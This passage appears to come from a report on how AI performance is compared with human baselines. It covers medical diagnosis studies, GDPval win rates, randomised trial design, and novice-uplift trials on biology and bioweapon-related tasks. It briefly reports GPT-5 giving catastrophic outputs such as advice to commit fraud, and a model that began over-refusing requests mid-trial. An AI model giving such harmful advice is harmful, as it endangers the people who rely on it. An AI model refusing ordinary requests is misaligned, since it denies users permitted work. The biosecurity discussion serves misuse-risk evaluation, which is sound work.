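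Another way to set a strong human baseline is to collect several human reviews of each paper and compare the AI with the best one. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University did this and found that GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers. This result is stronger than it looks because the best of several attempts is a high bar, as with the experts in TasteVal. If a paper has three human reviewers and the AI is exactly as good as they are, the AI will come top only a quarter of the time. King and Worthington instead selected good reviewers in advance and, for most papers, had only one review. They therefore compared the AI with strong individuals, whereas a journal usually combines the comments of two or three people.

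### Doctors without their usual resources

Peer reviewers worked much as they normally do, but the doctors in a 2025 Microsoft study worked under conditions that few doctors would accept in practice. Microsoft reported that an AI system diagnosed difficult cases four times as accurately as these doctors.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 304 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI being tested asks questions and orders tests, and a language model with the case file reveals each finding only on request. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. This grading is easier to check than GDPval's because each case has a known answer. Microsoft's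 own doctors graded a sample of the diagnoses and largely agreed with the grading model.

The system, called MAI-DxO, has a single language model play five doctors with different roles. One looks for flaws in the leading diagnosis, and another tries to avoid expensive tests. Built on OpenAI's o3, the system was right 79.9% of the time at an average cost of about $2,400 per case. The 21 doctors in the human baseline, who had a median of 12 years' experience, were right 19.9% of the time at a cost of $2,963. Most of the system's lead came from the underlying model, since o3 alone was right 78.6% of the time, though its tests cost $7,850 per case.

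The doctors could not use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. Nori and colleagues set this rule because the cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answer, and because some search engines show AI-written summaries, which might have offered hints. They also wanted to measure what doctors themselves can do, rather than how well the available AI tools perform.

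These are good reasons for an unaided baseline if the question is how much a doctor knows. The models were also limited to asking questions, ordering tests and giving a diagnosis, so the rules were formally the same for both sides. But a model has learned a large part of the medical literature during training, while doctors look up much of what they need, so taking away their references removes part of how they normally work.

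Nori and colleagues acknowledge most of the weaknesses of their baseline. In practice, doctors can consult colleagues, textbooks, clinical guidelines and even language models. All 21 doctors in the baseline were generalists (17 in primary care and four in hospitals), who would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist. The journal chose the cases for their difficulty, and none of the patients was healthy, so the test couldn't measure how often the AI would diagnose disease in healthy people.

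The doctors' pace may also have lowered their score. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each, less than a doctor would spend on a puzzling case in hospital.

Nori and colleagues raise the question of whether to compare AI with one doctor or a whole hospital, but leave it open. The choice could change the result a great deal. If five doctors each had an independent 20% chance of finding the diagnosis, and the group always recognised the right one, they would succeed 67% of the time. Real generalists would do worse because they tend to be stumped by the same cases, but a real team would include specialists.

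Preventing doctors from looking up the answers didn't require taking away everything else. The researchers could have blocked the journal and general search while providing textbooks and guidelines offline, or used unpublished cases and allowed normal searching. A second group working under those conditions would have shown how much of the fourfold gap was due to the restrictions. Without one, the study supports the claim that AI diagnoses rare and difficult cases far better than generalists working from memory. It doesn't show how AI compares with normal medical care. (Trials that give doctors AI measure something else again.)

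### From a win rate to a replaced task

A high win rate is good evidence that a model can produce the deliverable. Employers also need to know what happens when it fails, and finding the failures takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the net time saved, again assuming that a professional reviews the model's work and does the task from scratch if that work isn't good enough. Reviewing took 109 minutes on average, and doing the whole task took 404.

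| Model | Win rate | Speed-up with no review | Speed-up with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a professional, but using it this way saved only about 11% of the time. A model must win a little over 27% of comparisons (109 / 404) to save any time. With GPT-5.5's rate of 84.9% and the other figures unchanged, work would go about 2.3 times as fast. The calculation understates the models' usefulness in one respect, because a deliverable can lose to an expert's and still be usable. When other graders re-examined GPT-5's losing work, they considered nearly half of it acceptable but weaker than the human version, and they preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of cases.

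The graders also rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so this is roughly one deliverable in 55. In a win rate, such a failure counts as one loss, the same as a loss caused by a badly formatted slide. A professional's time on a task was worth $361 on average. If nobody checked the work and professionals never made such errors, the saving from using GPT-5 would disappear once the average catastrophe cost more than about $20,000.

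Professionals also make such errors, but Patwardhan and colleagues report no comparable rate for them. That rate would be the human baseline for deciding whether AI is safe enough to use. Measuring it would be expensive because serious errors are rare. Even if graders found none in 220 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 1.4%.

Another reason why winning on a task differs from taking over the job is that GDPval's requests contain everything needed to do the work. The test leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, private data, specialised company software or talking to other people. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. The public subset also has only five tasks for each occupation, so an employer can learn little from it about any one occupation.

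Someone also has to be accountable for the result. Turner accepts that AI may now be better at helping authors improve their papers, but thinks an accountable person should still decide what a journal publishes. Similarly, a lawyer who signs a contract or a doctor who signs a prescription has to check the work however good the model is. At GDPval's average review time, this checking alone would limit the speed-up to about 3.6 times, even for a model that won every comparison.

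## How trials of AI assistance choose and protect a control group

Comparing a lawyer's memo with a model's shows which is better, but not how much the model would help the lawyer. To measure that, researchers run randomised trials in which some people work with AI and a control group works without it. The result is the difference between the two groups, so errors in the control group can distort it even if the researchers measure the AI group perfectly.

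### What random assignment estimates

Let Y₁ be the score a person would get on a task with AI, and Y₀ the score the same person would get without it. The causal effect of AI on that person is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe both scores, because a person who has done the task one way is no longer new to it. Researchers can instead estimate the average effect by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI. If chance alone decides who gets AI, the two groups are alike on average in talent, motivation and everything else that affects scores, including traits nobody measured. The AI group's average score minus the control group's is then an unbiased estimate of the average of Y₁ − Y₀.

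Comparing people with their own earlier work is less reliable than comparing them with a separate control group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which non-experts planned simulated attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group planned without an AI model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Two other groups took part only on the first day, one with the model and one without. Comparing first-day plans made with and without the model isolates what the model adds. But the estimate for revision compares the first group's plans from the two days, so it combines the model's help with the benefit of another day's work. Separating the two would have required a group that revised its plans without the model.

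Even a randomised comparison depends on two assumptions. One person's score must not depend on which group other people are in, and "with AI" and "without AI" must each mean the same thing throughout the trial. Both are hard to guarantee when AI is built into everyday software and changes every few months. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about these problems in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, which ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews are more useful for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are.

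### What "internet only" means

Many trials give the control group the internet but no AI, which used to be a clear distinction. Search engines now often show an AI-written answer above or beside the links. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), a trial of search tools for medical questions, calls such summaries a de facto standard. A control group that sees them gets some help from AI. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that such summaries influenced participants' attitudes in an experiment with 2,004 US adults on disputed health topics such as raw milk.

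Suppose that novices succeed at a task 20% of the time with plain search, 28% with search that includes AI summaries, and 40% when they also have a chatbot. The chatbot group's advantage is 20 percentage points over the first group and 12 over the second. The larger figure measures what generative AI adds to older tools, and the smaller one measures what a chatbot adds to an ordinary search today. A reader who knows only that the control group had "internet access" can't tell which the trial measured.

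Trials differ in how they handle AI search summaries in the control group. Gupta and colleagues gave their control group "a traditional search engine", which could mean Google with or without AI summaries. In a study of novices working on biology problems at a computer, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had the control group search through Google's "Web" tab, which omits the summaries. This takes little effort to set up but relies on people remembering to use the tab. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used stricter controls in a study of 153 novices who spent eight weeks in a laboratory. Firewalls on the network and on each device blocked AI summaries and chatbot sites. The control group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, and could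 read discussion forums but not post in them.

Trials should describe the AI group's tools just as exactly. Hong and colleagues gave their AI group everything the control group had, plus the models, so they measured the effect of adding AI to internet access. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), the control group had Google with its AI features disabled, while the AI group had ChatGPT and no search engine, so the trial measured the effect of replacing Google with ChatGPT. That effect could be negative even if ChatGPT would help students who also kept Google.

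When AI tools are blocked, a control group searching the web can still find pages written by AI. McCaslin and colleagues note that evaluators sometimes specify "2023 level online resources" for this reason, but that this is hard to implement. Researchers may also have to block particular sites or search engines.

A strict ban also makes the control group less realistic, and in some occupations people may refuse to take part if they have to work without AI. The study of programming students reports that its version of Google differs from the one students normally use. One solution is to use two control groups, one with the AI summaries and one without. *Can You Tell Me?* includes both, plus a third group with an AI assistant that helps people judge what they read. Adding a group makes each group smaller. For example, 150 people can form two groups of 75 or three groups of 50. Practitioners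 also suggested agreeing on standard sets of control tools for common settings, which would make trials easier to compare but would need updating as ordinary tools change.

### Control participants who use AI anyway

In trials of AI assistance, people assigned to work without AI may use it anyway. This contamination is a bigger risk than in most drug trials because almost anyone can open a chatbot at home, while patients in a control group usually can't get the experimental drug.

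Hong and colleagues provided laptops and phones for use only during study hours, and barred participants from studying the tasks at home. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 people in the control group still reported using AI, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Leaving them out didn't change any of the conclusions. Self-reports may miss some cases, so practitioners suggested an amnesty after the trial, in which people can admit to using AI without losing their pay.

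McCaslin and colleagues recommend bonuses for trials that simulate determined attackers, because a bored participant is a poor stand-in for one, but bonuses also reward cheating. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people doing their written tasks by the hour, without bonuses, so that they had little to gain from cheating. This protects the control group but weakens motivation in both groups. The researchers also logged every use of AI on their own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere.

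Dropping control participants who used AI can make matters worse, because removing people for what they did during the trial undoes the balance that random assignment created. Suppose that AI raises everyone's chance of success by 20 percentage points, from an average of 20% to 40%, and that a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group then succeeds 25% of the time, and the measured effect falls to 15 points. If those who used AI were struggling participants who would have succeeded only 8% of the time without it, dropping them leaves a control group that succeeds 24% of the time and a measured effect of 16 points. If they were ambitious participants who would have succeeded 32% of the time without it, the remaining controls succeed 16% of the time and the measured effect is 24 points.

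*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends an intention-to-treat analysis as the main result. This analysis compares people by assigned group, whether or not they used AI, and gives 15 points in this example. As a check, researchers can estimate the effect on people who followed their assignment by dividing the difference in the groups' results by the difference in their rates of AI use. All of the AI group and a quarter of the control group used AI, so the estimate is 15 / (1 − 0.25), or 20 points. This correction works only if assignment affects results solely through AI use.

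The two estimates also suit different decisions. An employer who offers AI to a whole workforce should expect some people to ignore it, and the intention-to-treat effect includes them. A safety team worried about a determined attacker needs to know more about people who use the system heavily.

### Spillover between participants

People in the control group can benefit from AI without using it, which is called spillover. If a colleague in the AI group passes on a good template or a tip about the task, the control group's results improve and the measured effect shrinks. Hong and colleagues limited spillover by putting the two groups in separate rooms and blocking email and messaging apps. Trials can also have the groups work at different times or recruit people who don't know one another.

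Keeping the groups apart is difficult in schools and offices, so researchers there can assign whole classes or teams to one condition. This requires more participants, because members of a class tend to get similar results. If each class has m students and the correlation between classmates' results is r, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many participants as one that assigns students individually. With classes of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, that is 2.9 times as many, so 290 students provide about as much information as 100 assigned individually.

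Participants in a laboratory can affect one another even when they share no information. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of someone who contaminates a shared safety cabinet and ruins the next person's samples.

All these precautions make a trial less like normal work, where people share what they learn from AI. A trial that prevents sharing estimates how AI affects an isolated user, and may understate how much it helps a team. One practitioner suggested making more use of staged product releases. Researchers could compare people who get a tool early with people still waiting for it, in their own jobs and without recruiting participants. This works only if the order of release is unrelated to ability. Even then, people with the tool can pass on what they learn to colleagues who are still waiting.

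### Unequal skill with AI

Some participants know how to question a model, check its answers and send it photographs of a failed experiment, while others have barely used one. One interviewee expected a complete novice at using AI to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice.

Random assignment spreads this skill evenly on average, so in a large trial it doesn't bias the comparison. In a small trial, one group can end up with more skilled users by chance. If half of all participants are skilled with AI and each group has 20 people, the difference will be at least four skilled users about 27% of the time. *Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to measure AI skill before the trial starts and, in trials of fewer than 500 people, to randomise separately within skill levels. To learn whether AI helps skilled users more than unskilled ones,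 researchers need about four times as many participants as they need to detect an overall effect.

Training can narrow the gap, but a lesson on using AI for biology might also teach some biology. If only the AI group took the lesson, any benefit from that biology would look like a benefit from the AI. Hong and colleagues gave all participants the same four-hour course before assigning them to groups, using generic exercises that didn't cover the trial's tasks.

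Participants who have just taken a course on using AI no longer represent ordinary users. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the trial. To estimate how much people benefit from AI today, researchers should test users without training them first. A safety team deciding whether to release a model also has to consider how people will use it in a few years, and some training brings the trial closer to that situation. Practitioners complained that studies often don't say whether they are trying to estimate the effect of AI now or in the future.

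### Models that change during the trial

Paskov and colleagues list nine difficulties and consider only one specific to language models: the treatment can change during a study without anyone announcing it. One interviewee's team noticed that nominally the same model had begun to refuse many more requests. A change that reaches only some participants makes the treatment inconsistent. If everyone gets it at once, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but the result applies to a changing system instead of a single model.

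Long trials are the most exposed to new model releases. The eight-week laboratory trial ended on August 22, 2025, and its AI group gained access to GPT-5 on August 7 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18. The result therefore estimates the effect of having that summer's leading models and cannot be attributed to any one of them. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study by Zhang and colleagues, who added it to the available models. Only 11% of participants used it, and it made no significant difference to the results. The researchers also directed participants to whichever set of questions had the fewest completed attempts, so that the effect of any model change would be spread across the sets.

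The alternative is to fix the model version for the whole trial, which usually requires the developer's cooperation. The results then clearly apply to one model, but real users would switch to a better one when it appeared, and few people may still use the tested model by the time the researchers publish.

### A treatment that nobody can hide

Unlike patients given a placebo in a drug trial, participants in a trial of AI assistance know whether they are using a chatbot, and their expectations may affect their work. Members of the control group might be discouraged by not getting the AI, which would exaggerate its benefit. They might also work harder to prove that they don't need it, which would hide some of the benefit. The AI group may put in extra effort at first because the tool is new. Because these effects can bias the result in opposite directions, researchers can't correct for them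 by subtracting a standard amount.

Trials can at least hide the group assignments from the people who judge the results. In the laboratory trial, two coordinators who knew the assignments collected samples under coded names and mixed the groups' samples together. The staff who tested the samples and the analysts didn't know which group each sample came from. This works well for counting living cells, but less well for written work, where the style can reveal that AI was used.

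*Principles and Guidelines* also suggests giving the control group an interface with the same layout as the AI group's but without the AI, so that the benefits of a better interface aren't mistaken for those of a better model. But this may keep people from using the tools they would otherwise choose, and they can still notice that they have no AI. Some practitioners would not try to control for participants' expectations, since people who use AI outside a trial have expectations about it too.

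### Naming what the trial compares

*Principles and Guidelines* turns these and other precautions into 33 guidelines, based on established practice in medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Nobody has yet tested whether following the full set produces better trials.

*Principles and Guidelines* prefers "treatment effect" to "uplift" and advises researchers to drop the label "human uplift study", which doesn't describe how they measured the effect. Organisations also use "uplift" differently. The UK AI Security Institute has used it for help to people who want to cause harm, and the research organisation RAND has used it for any increase in human performance. OpenAI has sometimes used it for the improvement of one model version over another. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers name the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the counterfactual,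 meaning what people would have had instead of the AI.

By this rule, the laboratory study is a randomised trial of how mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI affect whether novices complete a series of virology tasks, compared with internet access with AI blocked by the researchers. The description is clumsy, but it prevents several misreadings. One interviewee complained that AI companies' reports often omit whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they sat an exam or planned a project.

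### How much evidence to demand

A trial's significance level is the chance that it reports an effect when there is none. Its power is the chance that it detects a real effect of a given size. For a fixed number of participants, lowering the significance level also lowers the power.

*Principles and Guidelines* sets the significance level at 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. It does so because early studies set precedents and because researchers in a young field can analyse their data in many ways until something looks significant. It allows looser levels for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

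In their 2026 framework for misuse trials, Vaccaro and colleagues instead treat failing to notice that a model helps people cause a catastrophe as worse than a false alarm. They therefore ask for trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would worry a safety team, at the usual 0.05 significance level. They also want only lenient corrections for testing several outcomes. If a trial measures 20 outcomes, a standard correction lowers the significance level for each from 0.05 to 0.0025, which could hide a real danger. Without a correction, a trial of a harmless model would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time, assuming the outcomes are independent. They recommend publishing both corrected and uncorrected results.

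To compare the two standards, suppose that AI improves the average score by 0.4 standard deviations, at the top of the range that *Principles and Guidelines* suggests planning for when no better estimate exists. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2(a + b)² / 0.4²,

where a is 1.96 for a significance level of 0.05 and 2.81 for 0.005, and b is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.64 for 95%.

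| Significance level | Power | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 98 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 162 |
| 0.005 | 80% | 166 |
| 0.005 | 95% | 248 |

The standard of Vaccaro and colleagues requires almost the same number of participants as a 0.005 level with the conventional 80% power. The dispute is therefore less about how large trials should be than about which type of error it is more important to prevent. Satisfying both sides would take nearly 500 participants. The median study in the interviews had 110, or 55 in each of two equal groups, which gives 55% power at the 0.05 level and 24% at 0.005.

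In a small trial, a strict significance level also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. With 55 people per group, a result reaches the 0.005 level only if the observed effect is at least 0.54 standard deviations, a third larger than the true effect of 0.4.

The right significance level depends on what people will do with the result. A strict level makes sense for a public claim that AI makes programmers more productive, because companies may spend years acting on a false one. It is a poor rule for deciding that a model is safe, because it makes real dangers easier to miss. The rule Gupta and colleagues use has the same problem. It counts uplift as "material" only if the effect is both statistically significant and large enough to matter, so a dangerous model could show no material uplift simply because the trial had too few participants. *Principles and Guidelines* itself treats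 evidence as a matter of degree, so a safety team could take precautions based on a p-value of 0.03 without claiming to have proved anything.

### When a trial finds no difference

In the laboratory trial, 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) completed the main series of tasks. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759). Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

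Imagine somebody who thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to double the odds or to have no effect. If AI doubles the odds, the chance of a non-significant result is 64%, and if it has no effect, the chance is about 95%. After seeing such a result, the probability that AI doubles the odds is

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) = 0.40.

The finding of "no significant difference" lowered the probability of a real effect only from 50% to 40%. In a trial with 95% power, the same finding would have lowered it to 5%.

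Misuse trials have often been much smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues list one with eight people per condition and another with ten. Neither found a significant effect. They also list an Anthropic trial in which people using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as the control group, but that difference was not significant either.

Researchers can use equivalence testing to show that an effect is absent or small. They decide in advance how large an effect must be to matter, then test whether the data rule out an effect beyond that limit in either direction. In the usual version, they conclude that the groups are equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the limits.

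The laboratory trial's ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62 and a 90% interval that reaches about 2.2. For these novices, tasks and models, the trial rules out a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect worth worrying about, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. The result is more reassuring in percentage points, since the data exclude an increase of more than about 7 points. Researchers have to decide what size of increase to rule out, and whether to measure it as a ratio or in percentage points, before they see the data. Otherwise they could pick whichever makes the model look safe.

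The number of people such a test requires depends largely on how hard the task is. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because AI can't add much where most people already succeed. This is good advice for detecting a large effect, but if almost nobody in the AI group succeeds either, the trial provides little information. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, far above what they observed. If AI has no effect and 6.6% of people succeed, ruling out a doubling of the success rate with 80% power takes about 360 people per group, compared with about 60 if 30% succeed. A pilot study large enough to estimate the control group's success rate can therefore reduce the size of the main trial by far more people than the pilot requires.

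## Trials of novices on biology tasks

AI developers and governments want to know whether AI could help someone with no biology training make a biological weapon. The early trials compared written plans. In 2024 RAND asked teams to plan hypothetical biological attacks, some with only the internet and others with an AI model as well. One of the two models tested slightly lowered the plans' scores and the other slightly raised them, but neither difference was statistically significant. That year OpenAI also tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. With the model, the biologists' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students' answers scored 0.25 points higher, but these gains weren't significant either.

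Anthropic followed in 2025 with small trials of its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models. According to Zhang and colleagues, people with access to the models did notably better at planning how to acquire bioweapons, and this contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. However, a plan that scores well can still fail when someone tries to carry it out.

Two larger studies followed in February 2026, one with tasks done at a computer and one with tasks done in a laboratory. They used largely the same AI models, from mid-2025. The computer study found a large benefit, while the laboratory study found no significant effect on its main outcome.

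### Eight tests at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, most of them from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices problems from eight tests. Ten, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the multiple-choice and short-answer questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and with only the web. The other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each to one of these two conditions for a coding or long design task, and most did only one task.

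Alternating between AI and web-only conditions compares participants with themselves, so differences in ability largely cancel out. But a participant may learn something from the AI on one question that helps with a later web-only question, which would raise the control score and hide part of the benefit. Six of the eight tests also relied on a small sample of ten people. Zhang and colleagues classed them as novices based on their self-reported backgrounds, yet one web-only participant's notes mention past laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls both February studies randomised controlled trials, but only the study of 47 programmers was one. These ten participants switched conditions in a fixed order.

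The table gives the average scores of novices with AI on six of the tests, along with other scores for comparison. Controls and experts could use the web but not AI.

| Test | Novices with AI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | Controls 5.1%, experts 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | Controls 10.4%, experts 31.0%, AI alone 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | Experts 32.5%, AI alone 49.2% |
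| LAB-Bench (practical research questions) | 42.2% | AI alone 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | AI alone 10.7% on average, best model 21.1% |
| Long-Form Virology (design exercise) | 53.4% | Controls 58.2% |

Novices with AI beat the controls on seven of the eight tests and beat the experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. On most tests, however, the best model working alone did better than the novices using AI.

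Some of these scores are based on very few answers. Zhang and colleagues used 60 virology questions, with two participants per question. If one of each pair had AI, the controls' 5.1% amounts to about three right answers, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 14%. Novices also appeared to outscore the AI alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, but this result is even weaker, and is poor evidence that novices add something to what the AI can do. Their score of 27.8% matches 5 right answers out of 18, for an interval from 10% to 53%. Some participants had also found questions from this test posted online, so the researchers stopped using it early.

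The virology test's all-or-nothing marking also makes the gap between the groups look wider. If every question listed five statements and people judged each one independently, the controls' score of 5.1% would mean they judged 55% of statements correctly, when guessing would get 50%. The experts would have judged 74% correctly and the novices with AI 77%. AI multiplied the share of perfect answers by 5.4, but would have multiplied the share of correct judgements by only 1.4. Both are real improvements, though the smaller figure is closer to how much more the novices got right.

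The programmers' results varied by task. On one coding task, those with AI averaged 77.8% and the controls averaged 16.7%, which matches seven of nine people succeeding with AI and one of six without it. On another, both groups scored zero.

### The test where AI made no difference

Long-Form Virology was the longest exercise, at up to 13 hours, and the only one on which the two groups didn't differ significantly. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because they gave every participant the scientific paper the exercise was based on. The controls didn't have to search the literature, so the AI group lost one of its main advantages. If this explanation is right, much of the benefit on the other tests came from finding and condensing information.

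There are other possible reasons. Only 15 people did the exercise, too few to detect a difference smaller than about one and a half standard deviations. The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, so they had to mark one part on seven criteria instead of ten. This affected both groups of novices equally, but it spoils the comparison with AI models, which the researchers marked on all ten.

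### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

The study's headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. If p is the probability of a right answer, the odds are p / (1 − p).

Zhang and colleagues also report that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The ratio of accuracies is

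0.17 / 0.05 = 3.4,

and the ratio of odds is

(0.17 / 0.83) / (0.05 / 0.95) = 3.9.

The difference between 3.9 and 4.16 could come from rounding, since an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise accuracy from exactly 5% to 18%. At the ends of the confidence interval, accuracy would rise to 12% or 27%, which is 2.4 or 5.3 times the starting level.

The error in calling 4.16 a ratio of accuracies is modest here only because the controls did so badly. When p₀ is the control group's accuracy and OR is the odds ratio, the ratio of accuracies is

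OR / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × OR).

The same odds ratio of 4.16 therefore describes very different improvements:

| Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Ratio of accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 20% | 51% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 94% | 1.2 |

Odds ratios are useful for combining tests of different difficulty, because they don't run into a ceiling at 100%.

### Novices with 90 minutes, experts with 30

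The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on the virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests. The novices who beat the experts therefore had AI and more time, while the experts had no AI. How the experts would have done with 90 minutes is unknown. More time hardly helped the controls, but experts might have used it better because they know what to look for.

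Participants submitted their best guess every 30 minutes, so the researchers could make a fairer comparison between the novices' answers at the 30-minute mark and the experts' final ones. The choice of time point probably matters for the pathogen test, where the scores of novices with AI rose as they worked. On the molecular biology test, the experts scored higher even with less time, so equal time might have widened their lead.

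On the virology test, the novices' lead of 5.5 percentage points over the experts is also uncertain. Their score of 27.7% is based on about 60 answers, so its interval runs from about 18% to 40%, which includes the experts' 22.2%. The data support the claim that AI raised novices to about the experts' level, but not above it.

The unequal time matters less for some judgements about risk. Someone planning an attack has no 30-minute limit, and a novice has less need to find a virologist if an afternoon with AI produces an answer as good as a virologist's quick opinion. An employer deciding whether to replace specialists would need a comparison with equal time.

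### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The other February study is the randomised laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues at the research group Active Site. Its 153 participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. About four in five were undergraduates, and half were in biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They had a list of goals, a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory that included materials they didn't need. Nobody told them which method to use.

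The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks, which used harmless materials and together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI and 5 of the 76 with only the internet did so. Results for the separate tasks are more informative, especially compared with the success rates that Hong and colleagues had assumed from pilot simulations when they planned the trial.

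| Outcome | Expected: internet only, with AI | Observed: internet only, with AI | Observed ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53%, 58% | 55%, 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 59%, 86% | 18%, 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 42%, 63% | 12%, 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| All three | 19%, 40% | 7%, 5% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

AI helped most with growing cells, which depends on careful technique, and least with cloning, which involves a lot of planning and choosing materials. The researchers had expected the opposite. Nobody could complete the sequence without succeeding at cloning, so at most 12 people with AI and 14 without it could have reached the main outcome. AI's help with the other tasks was therefore unlikely to affect that outcome.

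Two tasks lay outside the core sequence. In basic pipetting, 82% of the AI group and 78% of the control group succeeded, a ratio of 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25), which rules out a large relative benefit. In measuring RNA, 10% and 7% succeeded, respectively, a ratio of 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43). So few participants succeeded at this task that the result doesn't rule out much.

The evidence for a benefit is strongest for cell culture. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average (95% CI 1 to 11 days) and needed fewer attempts. Its success rate was also higher, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). But both p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the AI's favour, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks.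 Selecting people by attendance also weakens the protection random assignment gives against other differences between the groups.

Only participants who succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. This group included 53 people with AI and 42 without it, of whom 26% and 21% respectively produced the virus. The ratio of these rates is 1.2, compared with 1.54 among all participants. Part of AI's apparent help with virus production may therefore have been help with growing cells.

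### Pooling the tasks

After seeing how few people finished the hardest tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it should count for less than a planned one.

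They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial, gives the count as 16 out of 17. Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so an early lead carries over into the later steps. Still, the counts suggest that people with AI started more tasks and got further, which a pass-or-fail outcome doesn't capture.

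On cell culture, access to AI multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning was associated with a similar increase, with odds 1.9 times as high (95% CI 1.2 to 2.9). Two trials that recruit different kinds of novice could therefore get quite different baselines, even if both exclude anyone with laboratory training.

### A pilot with ten people

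*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (December 2025) reports an earlier and much smaller trial. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Each participant could make two attempts at the three-day task.

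| Result | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Final test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

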